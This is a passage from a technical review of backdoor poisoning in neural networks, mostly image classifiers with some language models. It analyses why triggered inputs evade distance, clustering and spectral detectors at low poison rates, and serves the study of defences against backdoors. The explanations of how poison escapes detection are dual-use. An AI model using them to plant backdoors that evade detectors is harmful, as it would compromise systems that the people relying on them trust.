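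*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* reports the most direct distance measurements. The network was a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with airplanes as the target class. The trigger, adapted from BadNets, was a white L that covers three pixels near the top right corner at the published code's default settings. Each image from the other nine classes had a 1% chance of being poisoned. That gives about 450 poisoned images at a time, or 0.9% of the training set and 8% of the images labelled "airplane".

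In the table, "spread" is the typical (root-mean-square) distance of a group's images from the group's mean. The last column combines the two before it, since the mean squared distance from the airplane mean equals the squared distance between the group's mean and the airplane mean plus the squared spread.

| Original class | Clean mean to airplane mean | Clean spread | Triggered mean to airplane mean | Triggered spread | Typical triggered image to airplane mean |
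|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane (target) | 0 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Automobile | 5.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Bird | 5.1 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Cat | 5.2 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Deer | 5.9 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Dog | 5.9 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Frog | 6.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Horse | 5.6 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Ship | 5.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Truck | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

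The trigger moves the other classes' means from a distance of 5.1 to 6.2 from the airplane mean to a distance of 1.1 to 1.8. A typical clean airplane is 2.2 from the airplane mean, and in every class except trucks, the typical triggered image is at least as close. By the "same region" standard, this network's triggered inputs have collapsed into the target class.

The triggered inputs must also have lost most of their source features. In the three-class example, adding the same vector to every triggered input left triggered cats and trucks as far apart as clean ones. In this network, the means of all nine triggered source groups lie within 1.8 of the airplane mean, and all but one lie within 1.6, so no two of them can be more than 3.4 apart.

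The distributions still differ in spread. All ten triggered groups are tighter than their clean counterparts, most by about half, and eight of the nine source groups have a spread of 1.4 or less, compared with 2.2 for clean airplanes. This is probably because the network responds mainly to the trigger, which is the same in every image, and passes on less of the varied content behind it.

Triggered airplanes give the clearest sign that a trace of the trigger remains. They already belong to the target class, so the network does not need to move them to match their label, and the attack never put the trigger on airplanes in training. The trigger still shifts their mean by 1.9, which puts it farther from the clean airplane mean than any triggered source group's mean, and reduces their spread from 2.2 to 0.9. Most of the shift is away from the origin, since the mean's length grows from 5.2 to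 6.7 while its direction turns by only about 11 degrees. This is expected if the trigger adds to the airplane's own evidence for "airplane".

The paper uses neural collapse to explain why poisoned samples should have nearly the same features as the target's images. The distances support this closeness, but the network is some way from full collapse, in which every spread would be close to zero. The paper leaves open how much the smaller spread of triggered images affects its theory.

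### Networks in which they land beside

Qi and colleagues used the same data set and target class and found two separate groups. They trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned samples, 0.3% of the training set and about 3% of the images labelled "airplane". The blended trigger covered the whole picture at 20% opacity. They augmented the images with random crops and horizontal flips, and averaged each result over three runs.

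To quantify the separation, they took all training images labelled as the target, divided them into clean and poisoned, and computed a silhouette score. For each image, let a be its average distance to the others in its own group and b its average distance to the images in the other group. The image's score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the silhouette score is the average over all images. A score near 0 means that the other group is no farther away than the image's own, and a negative one means that it is closer. BadNets scored 0.47 and blended poisoning 0.26. Treated as the score of a single image, 0.47 would put the other group 1.9 times as far away as its own, and 0.26 would put it 1.35 times as far.

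The blended attack had the lowest score of the six established attacks compared, below several that researchers regard as stealthier. It succeeded on 89.0% of triggered inputs, compared with 99.9% for BadNets. Despite its low score, its poisoned samples formed a visible cluster of their own. The best of four detectors that exploit such clusters removed 96% of those samples, though two removed none.

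The distances in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* are detailed enough to convert roughly into these scores. Two clean airplanes, each with a spread of 2.2, are typically 3.1 apart (the square root of 2 × 2.2²). A clean airplane and a triggered image from one of the other nine classes are typically 2.9 apart. Clean airplanes are therefore slightly closer to the triggered images than to each other, which gives them a score just below zero. Triggered images would score somewhat above zero because their group is tight, but they are only 8% of the total, so the overall silhouette score comes out near 0, compared with the 0.47 that Qi and colleagues measured for BadNets.

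The conversion uses root-mean-square distances in place of plain averages and starts from rounded figures, but those errors are far too small to explain the gap. The two studies therefore found different geometries, with a small patch putting triggered inputs inside the target class in one network and beside it in the other.

In the poisoned CIFAR-10 networks that Gu, Javidi and colleagues studied, every training image ended up closest to the mean of the class the network assigned it to. A poisoned sample that the network classifies as "airplane" must therefore lie closer to the airplane mean than to the mean of its original class. But the poisoned samples could still either mix with the real airplanes or sit beside them, and the airplane mean in that test included the poisoned samples.

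### What a picture of feature space can show

Many claims about collapse and separation are based on two-dimensional plots of embeddings that have 64 or 512 dimensions. The two usual methods reduce the dimensions differently, and each can mislead in a different way.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the points vary most and projects the points onto the first two. Projection can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it, so a gap on the plot is a real gap, at least for the images shown. Overlap proves little, because two groups may differ in a direction that the plot leaves out.

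Tang and colleagues used PCA to plot clean signs from the target class and triggered signs from two other classes in a traffic-sign network with a class-wide backdoor. In an unpoisoned network, the three groups were easy to tell apart. In the poisoned one, the triggered signs from the two source classes partly merged with each other but stayed apart from the target's own signs. Because PCA cannot create a gap, this is good evidence that the triggered signs land beside the target class. The partial merging also fits the idea that the trigger largely overrides the picture's original content.

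Their plot of a source-specific backdoor showed the opposite, with triggered and clean images mixed together, and they described the two as indistinguishable in that view. Qi and colleagues later ran the same kind of attack on CIFAR-10 with standard augmentation and measured a silhouette score of 0.29, slightly higher than for blended poisoning. The data sets and networks differ, so the later result doesn't refute the earlier plot, but it does show why overlap in two dimensions is weak evidence of overlap in all of them. The same caution applies to the PCA plots in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, where triggered images cluster near the airplanes, so the paper's full-dimensional distances are stronger evidence than its plots.

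The other method, t-SNE, is designed to keep close neighbours together. It converts distances into probabilities that two points are neighbours, then arranges the points on a plane so that their probabilities there match the original ones as closely as possible. Two separate clusters on a t-SNE plot suggest that few points in one group have close neighbours in the other. The width of the gap and the size of each cluster have no fixed meaning, because t-SNE can stretch some distances and shrink others. Qi and colleagues' plots show poisoned and clean samples in separate clusters for all six established attacks, which supports separation but doesn't show how far apart the groups are.

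Tajalli and colleagues ranked attacks by how well they hide, using a measure of overlap between clean and poisoned groups. They did this once on the raw 512-dimensional embeddings and once on t-SNE plots of the same embeddings. Repeating t-SNE with new random seeds hardly changed the ranking (the average correlation between seeds was at least 0.93). But the t-SNE ranking matched the raw one less closely, with a correlation of only 0.52 on CIFAR-10 and 0.53 on CIFAR-100, though it reached 0.84 on Imagenette.

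### What moves the result

Tajalli and colleagues (October 2026) also made the broadest set of measurements, computing silhouette scores for the ResNet-18 networks whose success rates appear in the first section. They calculated the scores from t-SNE plots, so the values aren't directly comparable with those of Qi and colleagues.

| Data set | BadNets, 5% | BadNets, 0.3% | Blended, 5% | Blended, 0.3% |
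|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Imagenette | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Most of the scores show clear separation. Retraining on CIFAR-10 with new random seeds typically changed a score by about 3%, so the larger differences in the table are unlikely to be noise.

The exception is blended poisoning on Imagenette at a 5% poison rate. The attack succeeded 98.9% of the time, so a failed backdoor can't explain why the clean and poisoned groups overlap (silhouette score 0.02). On the same plot, the spreads of the two groups added up to about three times the distance between their centres, compared with 0.4 times for BadNets. The distances in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* give a ratio of about 2.5, but they were measured in the full feature space. In these two cases, triggered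 inputs come closest to landing inside the target class.

A second measure compares the distributions of clean and triggered embeddings along directions that matter for classification. On Imagenette, it was 1.60 for the blended attack, not much less than the 1.78 for BadNets, but 0.04 for another attack that succeeded only 1% of the time. Triggered inputs from a failed attack stay in their own classes, far from the target, so that last value should have been large if the measure captured separation from the target class. The measure seems instead to capture how far the trigger moves images away from ordinary ones in general. If so, the blended attack's triggered inputs could land among the target's images and still give a value of 1.60.

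A higher poison rate goes with more separation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and with less on Tiny ImageNet. On Imagenette, it goes with more separation for BadNets and less for the blended attack. Part of this may come from the score itself. At a 5% poison rate, Tiny ImageNet has ten poisoned samples for every clean target image, and Tajalli and colleagues warn that such imbalance makes the score hard to interpret. The poison rate may also have a real effect in both directions. In the linear model of Flynn and colleagues, a larger share of poisoned samples can strengthen the learned response to a weak training trigger and weaken the response to a strong one, but that result concerns a classifier's weights and is not direct evidence about clusters. The higher poison rate in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* is a poor explanation for the merger it reports, since a higher rate went with more separation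 on CIFAR-10.

The number of different poisoned images may matter more than the poisoning rate. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* describes two versions of its attack, one that fixes the poisoned images in advance and one that draws a new 1% at every pass through the data. Over 90 passes, the second version would add the trigger to about 60% of all non-airplane images, or roughly 27,000 different images, compared with the fixed 150 of Qi and colleagues. Training on that many would strongly push the network toward ignoring the image behind the trigger. The paper doesn't specify which version produced its distances.

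Inputs with patch triggers usually separate more from the target class than inputs with blended triggers, both in the experiment of Qi and colleagues and in most of the table above. This comparison doesn't isolate trigger size, because patches and blends also differ in contrast and in how much of the picture they leave untouched. Inputs with the three-pixel L, which is smaller than the usual BadNets square, merged more completely with the target class, but the network and training also differed.

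On CIFAR-10 at a 5% poison rate, Tajalli and colleagues measured scores of 0.51 for BadNets and 0.52 for blended poisoning in VGG16, another convolutional network. These are close to the ResNet-18 values. In a small vision transformer, the scores were 0.26 and 0.43, which reverses the ResNet order. Both attacks succeeded at least 98.9% of the time in all three networks. But the transformer was a weaker classifier, with a clean accuracy of about 81% compared with 94%, so the change may reflect poorer features as much as the architecture.

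All these figures are for the embedding just before the last layer. Earlier layers can differ. Ahlers and colleagues found this when they subtracted the trigger's effect partway through a network and restored the true labels.

Qi and colleagues report that augmentation can change the results of defences considerably, and they attribute the visible separation of the source-specific attack partly to it. The order in which the trigger and augmentation are applied may also matter. If an attacker only supplies data, the trigger is already in the pictures when the victim crops and flips them, so it shifts between training passes and is sometimes mirrored. The code for *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* crops and flips first, then adds its L-shaped trigger to the same three pixels every time. A fixed pattern should be easier to learn, but none of these studies varied only the trigger's position.

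## Why do distance-based detectors miss them?

A distance-based detector flags an input if its embedding lies unusually far from those of clean images. It misses triggered inputs that land among the target class's own images, because their distances are normal. It can also miss triggered inputs that form a separate group, if clean images vary by more than the gap between that group and them, or if the poisoned samples have distorted the averages from which the detector measures distance.

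### Four ways to measure distance

Let h be the embedding of an input that the network labels "bird", and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of the bird class. The simplest test computes the ordinary (Euclidean) distance to the class mean,

D(h) = ‖h − μ‖

and flags h if D exceeds a threshold. Defenders usually set the threshold from clean images, for example so that 5% of them exceed it.

Mahalanobis distance uses the class's own spread in each direction as its unit:

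M(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

If the bird class's features have a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 0.2 along another, a step of 1 is 0.5 standard deviations along the wide axis and 5 along the narrow one.

Other tests use an embedding's neighbours and need no class mean. A nearest-neighbour test takes the distance from h to the k-th closest clean embedding. The local outlier factor compares densities, since a gap that is normal in a sparse part of a class may be suspicious in a crowded part. The density at a point is roughly one divided by the average distance to its k nearest neighbours, and

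LOF(h) = (average density at the k neighbours of h) / (density at h)

A value near 1 is normal. A value well above 1 means that h lies in emptier space than its neighbours do.

A defender can run any of these tests on a training set, one class at a time, or on the inputs to a finished model, using trusted clean images for comparison. In a training set, the neighbour tests can miss poisoned samples that form a tight group. If there are 150 in the group, for example, each one's nearest neighbours are also poisoned, so the distances are small and the local outlier factor is close to 1.

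### Triggered inputs that lie closer than clean ones

Distance-based detectors fail most plainly in the network from *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*. For eight of the nine non-airplane classes, a typical triggered image lies closer to the airplane mean than a typical clean airplane does. A test based on distance to that mean therefore rates most triggered images as more typical airplanes than the real ones.

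Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because a threshold low enough to catch most triggered birds would also flag most real airplanes. Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random triggered input a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the centre-distance test would probably score lower in this network. Mahalanobis distance might do better, but we can't tell from the published figures, which give each group's total spread but not its spread in each direction.

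A defender could reverse the test and flag embeddings that lie too close to the mean. That would fail on the networks of Qi and colleagues, where the poisoned samples lie beside the target class. By a rough conversion from their silhouette scores, a typical BadNets sample was about 2.5 times as far from the clean mean as a typical clean image, and a typical blended sample about 1.6 times as far. On these networks, an ordinary distance test has a good chance of detecting BadNets samples and a weaker chance of detecting blended ones. The defender doesn't know in advance which kind of network they have, so they can't tell which test to use.

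### A gap in a narrow direction

Direction matters as well as distance. Suppose the clean birds have a variance of 4 along the horizontal axis of the sheet of paper and 0.04 along the vertical axis, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.2. Suppose also that all triggered inputs sit at one point, 1 unit above the mean.

In Euclidean distance, a typical clean bird is 2.0 from the mean and the triggered spot is 1 from it, so a Euclidean test misses the spot. In Mahalanobis distance, a typical clean bird is 1.4 from the mean and the spot is 1/0.2 = 5 from it, so the spot stands out.

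The calculation assumes that the defender knows the mean and covariance of the clean birds. A defender who searches a training set has to estimate them from everything labelled "bird", including the poison. The poisoned samples pull the mean toward themselves and stretch the covariance in their own direction, which makes them look less unusual. Statisticians call this masking. Let ε be the share of the class that is poisoned, δ the distance from the clean mean to the triggered spot, and σ the clean standard deviation in that direction. The mean moves by εδ, the variance becomes (1 − ε)(σ² + εδ²), and the spot's Mahalanobis distance works out as

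M = δ√(1 − ε) / √(σ² + εδ²)

With 3% poison, the distance falls from 5 to 3.7. The table gives other values for the same example, and its last column shows the limit, √((1 − ε)/ε), that M approaches as δ grows.

| Share of the target class poisoned | Mahalanobis distance of the triggered spot | Limit, however far away the spot is |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | none |
| 1% | 4.4 | 9.9 |
| 3% | 3.7 | 5.7 |
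| 9% | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For a Gaussian class in two dimensions, a defender who accepts 5% false alarms would set the distance threshold at about 2.4. The spot where poisoned images cluster is easy to catch when they make up 3% of the class, which is about the share that Qi and colleagues used. At 9%, the share produced by 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the spot is barely above the threshold. In CIFAR-100, 500 poisoned images make up half of the class, and the spot's distance is smaller than a typical clean image's, no matter how strong the trigger is. Robust covariance estimates, which give extreme samples less influence, reduce masking when the poison is a small minority.

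### Many dimensions and few clean images

Trusted clean images remove the masking problem, but a Mahalanobis test can still fail when embeddings have many dimensions. The test adds up squared deviations in every direction with equal weight. A trigger that shifts embeddings by five standard deviations in one direction adds 25 to the squared distance. In two dimensions, the squared distances of clean images average 2, so an extra 25 stands out clearly. In 512 dimensions, they average 512 with a standard deviation of 32, so the extra 25 is less than one standard deviation.

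The next table assumes Gaussian classes and a triggered group with the same spread as the clean one. The three largest embedding sizes are those Qi and colleagues give for ResNet-20, VGG-16 and MobileNet-V2.

| Dimensions | Squared distance, clean (mean ± standard deviation) | Squared distance, triggered | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 ± 2 | 27 ± 10 | 0.999 |
| 64 | 64 ± 11 | 89 ± 15 | 0.91 |
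| 512 | 512 ± 32 | 537 ± 34 | 0.71 |
| 1,280 | 1,280 ± 51 | 1,305 ± 52 | 0.64 |

The trigger has the same effect in every row, so a detector that examined the right direction would do equally well in all of them. A related problem with Euclidean distance is that a point's near and far neighbours lie at increasingly similar distances as the number of dimensions grows.

The defender also has to estimate Σ, which has 131,328 separate entries for a 512-number embedding, and may have few clean images to estimate it from. In *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025) gave two of the detectors they compared the default ten clean images per class. Ten images can show variation in at most nine directions, so a covariance matrix estimated from them has no inverse, and a Mahalanobis test on a single class can't use it directly.

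A common remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with that of a round cloud of the same average variance. In the two-dimensional example, mixing in 10% of the round cloud raises the variance of the narrow axis from 0.04 to 0.24, so the triggered spot's distance drops from 5 to 2.0, below the threshold. Shrinkage inflates the variance by the largest factor in the narrowest directions, where Mahalanobis distance had its advantage over Euclidean distance.

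Fu, Veldanda and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection*, tested distance detectors on backdoored networks, using a clean validation set for comparison (5,000 images for CIFAR-10). They ran the local outlier factor on three measures of an embedding's size: the sum of its absolute values, its length and its largest entry. They flagged an input only if those numbers were unusual for every class. They also ran a Mahalanobis detector published in 2018. The table covers the eight single-trigger, single-target networks for which they report both tests.

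| Data and trigger | Triggered inputs missed, local outlier factor | Triggered inputs missed, Mahalanobis | Clean inputs flagged, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, background pattern | 34% | 0% | 13% |
| Traffic signs, white box | 99.9% | test failed | – |
| Traffic signs, moving square | 0.5% | test failed | – |
| Traffic signs, photo filter | 98% | test failed | – |
| CIFAR-10, box and circle | 0.1% | 0% | 14% |
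| CIFAR-10, triangle and square | 0.2% | 0% | 14% |
| Faces, sunglasses | 100% | 18% | 8% |
| Faces, lipstick | 95% | 8% | 9% |

The local outlier factor flagged at most 0.5% of clean inputs in these networks, so some of its misses come from a strict threshold. But the threshold can't explain why it caught nearly every moving square and almost no white boxes. Three size measurements are also a crude summary, since two embeddings can point in different directions even if they have the same length.

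To help explain the pattern, Fu and colleagues trained a fresh classifier on the embeddings of clean images and flagged any input that it labelled differently from the backdoored network. This caught 96% of the traffic signs with the white box, so their embeddings must have kept enough of their original features for a classifier trained without the trigger to label them differently. On CIFAR-10 images with the box and circle, the fresh classifier caught less than 6%. It assigned the rest to the target class, so their embeddings lay on the target's side of its decision boundary, but they were abnormal in size and the local outlier factor caught them. Flagging any input that failed either check cut the misses to about 10% or less in seven of the eight networks. With the photo filter, the combined checks still missed 79%.

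For some triggers, the combined defence depended heavily on the number of clean images. When that number was halved, the attack success rate rose from 0.1% to 37.6% for the box-and-circle trigger and from 1.5% to 20.7% for the white box. It stayed below 1% for the moving square and both face triggers.

### Activation clustering

Activation clustering looks for two groups within a class, so it needs neither clean images nor a limit on how far an embedding may lie from the mean. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that the network gives poisoned and clean birds the same label for different reasons, and that its activations should reflect this. Their method has four steps:

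1. Train a network on the untrusted data, record its last hidden layer for every training image, and sort the results by label.
2. Reduce each embedding to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of one another. This lessens the problem of distances becoming alike.
3. Divide each class in two with k-means, which places two centres so that the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearer centre is as small as possible.
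4. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues proposed three ways to decide. The first is to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and check whether it still assigns those images their original label. This worked best but requires another training run. The second, which takes less computation, is to compare the clusters' sizes. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half (70 to 30 at worst), while a poisoned class split into a large clean part and a small poisoned one. The third is to compute a silhouette score for the two clusters and suspect the class if the score exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

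With 10% poison, the clusters separated poisoned from clean digits with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. They also worked well when the poison came from three different digits and the target class was a mixture of three digits. The silhouette check was less reliable. A class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied the same check to triggers that work on unpoisoned networks. The scores of clean sets and of sets containing triggered images overlapped, and many of the highest scores belonged to clean sets.

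In the 2018 experiments, poison made up about 10% to 33% of the target class. Qi and colleagues later tried much less poison. Their version of the defence removes any cluster that holds less than 35% of its class. Poison rates, unlike these percentages, are shares of the whole training set.

| Data set | Attack | Poison rate | Poisoned samples removed | Clean samples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
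| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 0.3% | 100% | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 0.6% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 0.6% | 85.3% | 16.1% |
| Traffic signs | BadNets | 0.5% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Traffic signs | Blended | 0.3% | 84.8% | 6.9% |
| Imagenette | Logo patch | 1% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Imagenette | Blended | 0.3% | 0% | 3.2% |

With 150 poisoned samples on CIFAR-10, activation clustering removed all the BadNets poison and none of the blended poison. A network retrained on the blended data after this filtering still gave the target label to 87.8% of triggered inputs, compared with 89.0% before. Qi and colleagues tested the defence with and without data augmentation and reported the result more favourable to it.

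The zeros in the second row mean that the defence removed nothing, so k-means must have split every class into two clusters, each with at least 35% of the images in that class. Only 3% of the images labelled "airplane" were poisoned, so k-means must have split that class by some difference among the real airplanes.

A short calculation shows why k-means does this. Separating a group with share ε, whose mean lies δ from the mean of the rest, lowers the average squared distance to the nearest centre by ε(1 − ε)δ². Cutting a Gaussian cloud through the middle, across a direction with standard deviation σ, lowers it by (2/π)σ², or about 0.64σ². Between these two divisions, k-means favours the poisoned group only if

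ε(1 − ε)δ² > 0.64σ²

where σ belongs to the direction in which the class varies most. At a 3% share, the poisoned group must be 4.7 standard deviations away. At 10% it needs 2.7, and at 33% only 1.7. (The calculation leaves out the reduction to ten components, which can change the scale of each direction.) In the two-dimensional example, separating the 3% of poison would gain 0.03 and cutting the birds in half would gain 2.5, so k-means would cut the birds in half. The difference between the 2018 results and the later ones is therefore about what one would expect from the poison rates alone.

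Doubling the poison helped the defence against the blend, but it discarded roughly 8,000 clean images to remove about 256 of 300 poisoned samples. At the lower rate, the defence removed 100% of the BadNets samples, but also 7.1% of the clean ones, or about 3,500 images. A removed cluster can hold at most about 1,800 images, so the defence must also have discarded clusters from unpoisoned classes that had split unevenly for reasons unrelated to any trigger.

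On Imagenette, even an opaque patch went undetected, although patched images made up about 9% of the target class, so poison share can't be the whole explanation. Imagenette's photographs are larger and more varied than CIFAR-10's, which may give k-means more natural differences to cluster by.

### What a false alarm costs

A detector can separate triggered inputs from clean ones well and still be of little use if triggered inputs are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and that 1 input in 1,000 has the trigger. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are triggered and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean inputs, so fewer than 2% of the inputs it flags are triggered. For half of them to be triggered, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%.

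In experiments by Fu and colleagues, a Mahalanobis detector caught every triggered CIFAR-10 image but also flagged 14% of the clean ones. If 1 in 1,000 inputs were triggered, about 0.7% of its alarms would be real. A company that refused every flagged input would turn away about one legitimate customer in seven.

False alarms are less of a problem when the defender is searching a training set. If 3% of a class is poisoned, the detector with 95% detection and 5% false alarms is right about 37% of the images it flags. The defender can also tolerate losing some clean images. In the BadNets test of Qi and colleagues, discarding 7.1% of them lowered clean accuracy only from 91.5% to 91.4%. But if the defender applies the same threshold to all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, every class loses about 5% of its clean images, even those that are not poisoned, and the total number of alarms doesn't show which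 class was attacked.

### Coarse statistics and finer ones

Hu, Ding and colleagues, in *DUP* (2026), blame some of these failures on detectors that rely on "coarse-grained feature statistics", such as distances from all layers combined into one number. Their example is DAN, a detector for language models. Against a version of BadNets that uses a rare word as the trigger, DAN had an AUROC of 0.91 on BERT, a small language model from 2018, but 0.62 on the newer and larger LLaMA 3B.

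Hu and colleagues' own detector computes Mahalanobis distance only in the three layers where clean classes separate best, and adds a measure of how the embedding changes between layers. On LLaMA, it reached an AUROC of 0.94 with both parts and 0.96 with the distance alone, so distance worked well for this attack and model when measured in the right layers. On BART, another language model, adding the second measure raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.99.

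A single score for a whole class can also be misleading. Many detectors that examine a trained model score each class, for example by the highest confidence that any input can produce for it, and flag a class whose score is extreme. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, point out that a clean class may score just as high because it is easy to tell from the others, and that a weak trigger adds little to the target class's score. They suppress each class's ordinary features while computing its score, so that the score should stay high only if a trigger contributes to it.

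Any such statistic also depends on the images used to compute it. Tajalli and colleagues note that two models can have similar embedding distributions but different internal mechanisms, so a normal result on one sample of images doesn't show that a model has no backdoor.

Aseervatham and colleagues instead look for what poisoned images have in common. A fixed trigger puts the same pattern in the same place, so the pixels under it vary less across poisoned images than other pixels do. Their method trains very small networks, with one or two convolutional layers, on the untrusted data. These networks learn the trigger easily and ordinary classes badly, so the 20 images they classify most confidently in each class are likely to be poisoned if that class was attacked. The method then keeps the pixels that strongly affect the prediction and vary little across those 20 images. It pastes the resulting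 pattern onto images from other classes, and if their predicted label changes to the suspect one, it trains a detector for the pattern and uses it to search the whole data set.

The method doesn't use distance in feature space or a trusted clean set. With blended triggers, one target class and 10% of the training set poisoned, it reached an average F1 score of 96.3% on CIFAR-10 and 91.6% on Tiny ImageNet. F1 is high only if the method finds most of the poison and flags few clean images. At 10% opacity, the scores were 93.3% and 83.1%. Only one of the six triggers covered the whole image, so most of these attacks used faded patches or small pictures.

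A poison rate of 10% is also very high. At that rate, poisoned images make up about half of the target class on CIFAR-10 and about 95% on Tiny ImageNet, where the few clean images would be the outliers in any distance test. When Aseervatham and colleagues poisoned every class with images from the class before it, only about a tenth of each class was poisoned, and the average F1 score fell to 73.3% on CIFAR-10 and 17.2% on Tiny ImageNet. The larger number of targets may explain part of the drop, but the lower share of poison probably does too. They did not test the 3% rate at which activation clustering missed the blended attack.

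## How do spectral audits of the training set find what distance misses?

A distance test adds up an embedding's deviations in every direction, so deviations in hundreds of other directions can hide a trigger that shifts the embedding in only one. A spectral audit takes all the training images with one label, finds a direction in which their embeddings vary unusually, and scores each image along it. This can work because images that the trigger has shifted in the same way add variance along the line between them and the rest of the class.

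### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed the original version. The defender has an untrusted training set and no clean images, and proceeds as follows:

1. Train a network on all the data and record a late layer's output for every training image.
2. Take the images with one label, compute their mean embedding and subtract it from each of them.
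3. Find the direction v in which these centred embeddings vary most (the first principal component).
4. Score each image by its squared position along that direction, (v·(h − μ))².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned samples. Repeat for every other label.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples, and the method removes a fixed number of samples from every class, including classes that contain no poison.

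Tran and colleagues also give a condition under which the direction of greatest variance separates the two groups. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, Δ the vector between the clean mean and the poisoned mean, and σ² a limit that neither group's variance exceeds in any direction. It is enough that

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

At 10% poison, the means must be at least 7.7σ apart, and at 3%, 14.1σ. The reason lies in the covariance of the whole class:

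Σ_class = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the line between the means and nothing at right angles to it. The other two terms together contribute at most σ² in any direction. If the gap meets the condition, the added variance is so much larger than σ² that v must lie within about 35 degrees of Δ, and the two means are still at least 2σ/√ε apart along v. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share ε of either group lies more than σ/√ε from its own mean in that direction. A cut halfway between the means therefore puts at most a share ε of each group on the wrong side. (The method measures scores from the mean of the whole class, which changes the sums slightly, and Tran and colleagues did not try to optimise the constant 6.)

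The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. For two of the paper's experiments with 500 poisoned images, the published means and variances imply gaps of about 4.0σ and 5.6σ. The condition requires 8.1σ at that share of poison, yet the method removed nearly all the poisoned images. If a class varied equally in every direction, even a small gap would in principle make the trigger's direction the one with the most variance. The condition requires a large gap because the shape of the class is unknown, and the class may vary widely in some directions but little in the trigger's direction.

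### What the plain method removes

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet. Each backdoor had one source class and one target, such as airplanes labelled "bird", and its trigger was a coloured pixel, an X or an L. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the target's 5,000 clean ones. With only one source class, these attacks aren't class-wide, and poisoned images that all show airplanes may be easier to find as a group than images from all nine non-target classes.

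When the training set contained 500 poisoned images, one pass of the spectral audit left at most 7 of them in place for each of 18 backdoors. With 250, it left none for half of the backdoors and 57 in the worst case. In every run that left more than four, the attack success rate was below 90% before the audit, so a trigger that the network learns poorly also seems to leave a weaker trace. After retraining, the success rate was always within 1.5 percentage points of the rate for a network trained only on clean images.

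The same test on raw pixels found nothing usable, and the lengths of poisoned and clean embeddings overlapped too much to tell them apart. The researchers also merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", to make the clean images more varied, and poisoned it with cars. The method still removed every poisoned car. However, the published results favour the method because they are for the layer where removal worked best on average, and a defender who doesn't know which images are poisoned can't pick a layer that way.

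In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with fewer poisoned images. They changed one pixel in pictures of trucks and labelled the pictures "deer". The table compares the plain method with theirs, which the next part explains. Success rates are for triggered trucks.

| Poisoned images | Success, no defence | Removed by spectral signatures | Success after retraining | Removed by SPECTRE | Success after retraining |
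|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |
| 62 | 33.1% | 0 | 51.9% | 59 | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, spectral signatures removed about 188 clean deer images and none of the poisoned ones, and the retrained network was more vulnerable than the original. Hayase and colleagues attribute the added vulnerability to the loss of clean images. But removing 188 clean images raises the poisoned share of the class only from 2.4% to 2.5%, so chance differences between training runs probably explain some of the added vulnerability.

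How much poison the plain method removes depends on the source and target classes as well as the amount of poison. Across nine other source-target pairs, it removed between 195 and 491 samples when 500 were poisoned with a one-pixel trigger, and between 0 and 94 when 125 were. SPECTRE removed at least 493 of the 500 and at least 118 of the 125.

### Why whitening helps

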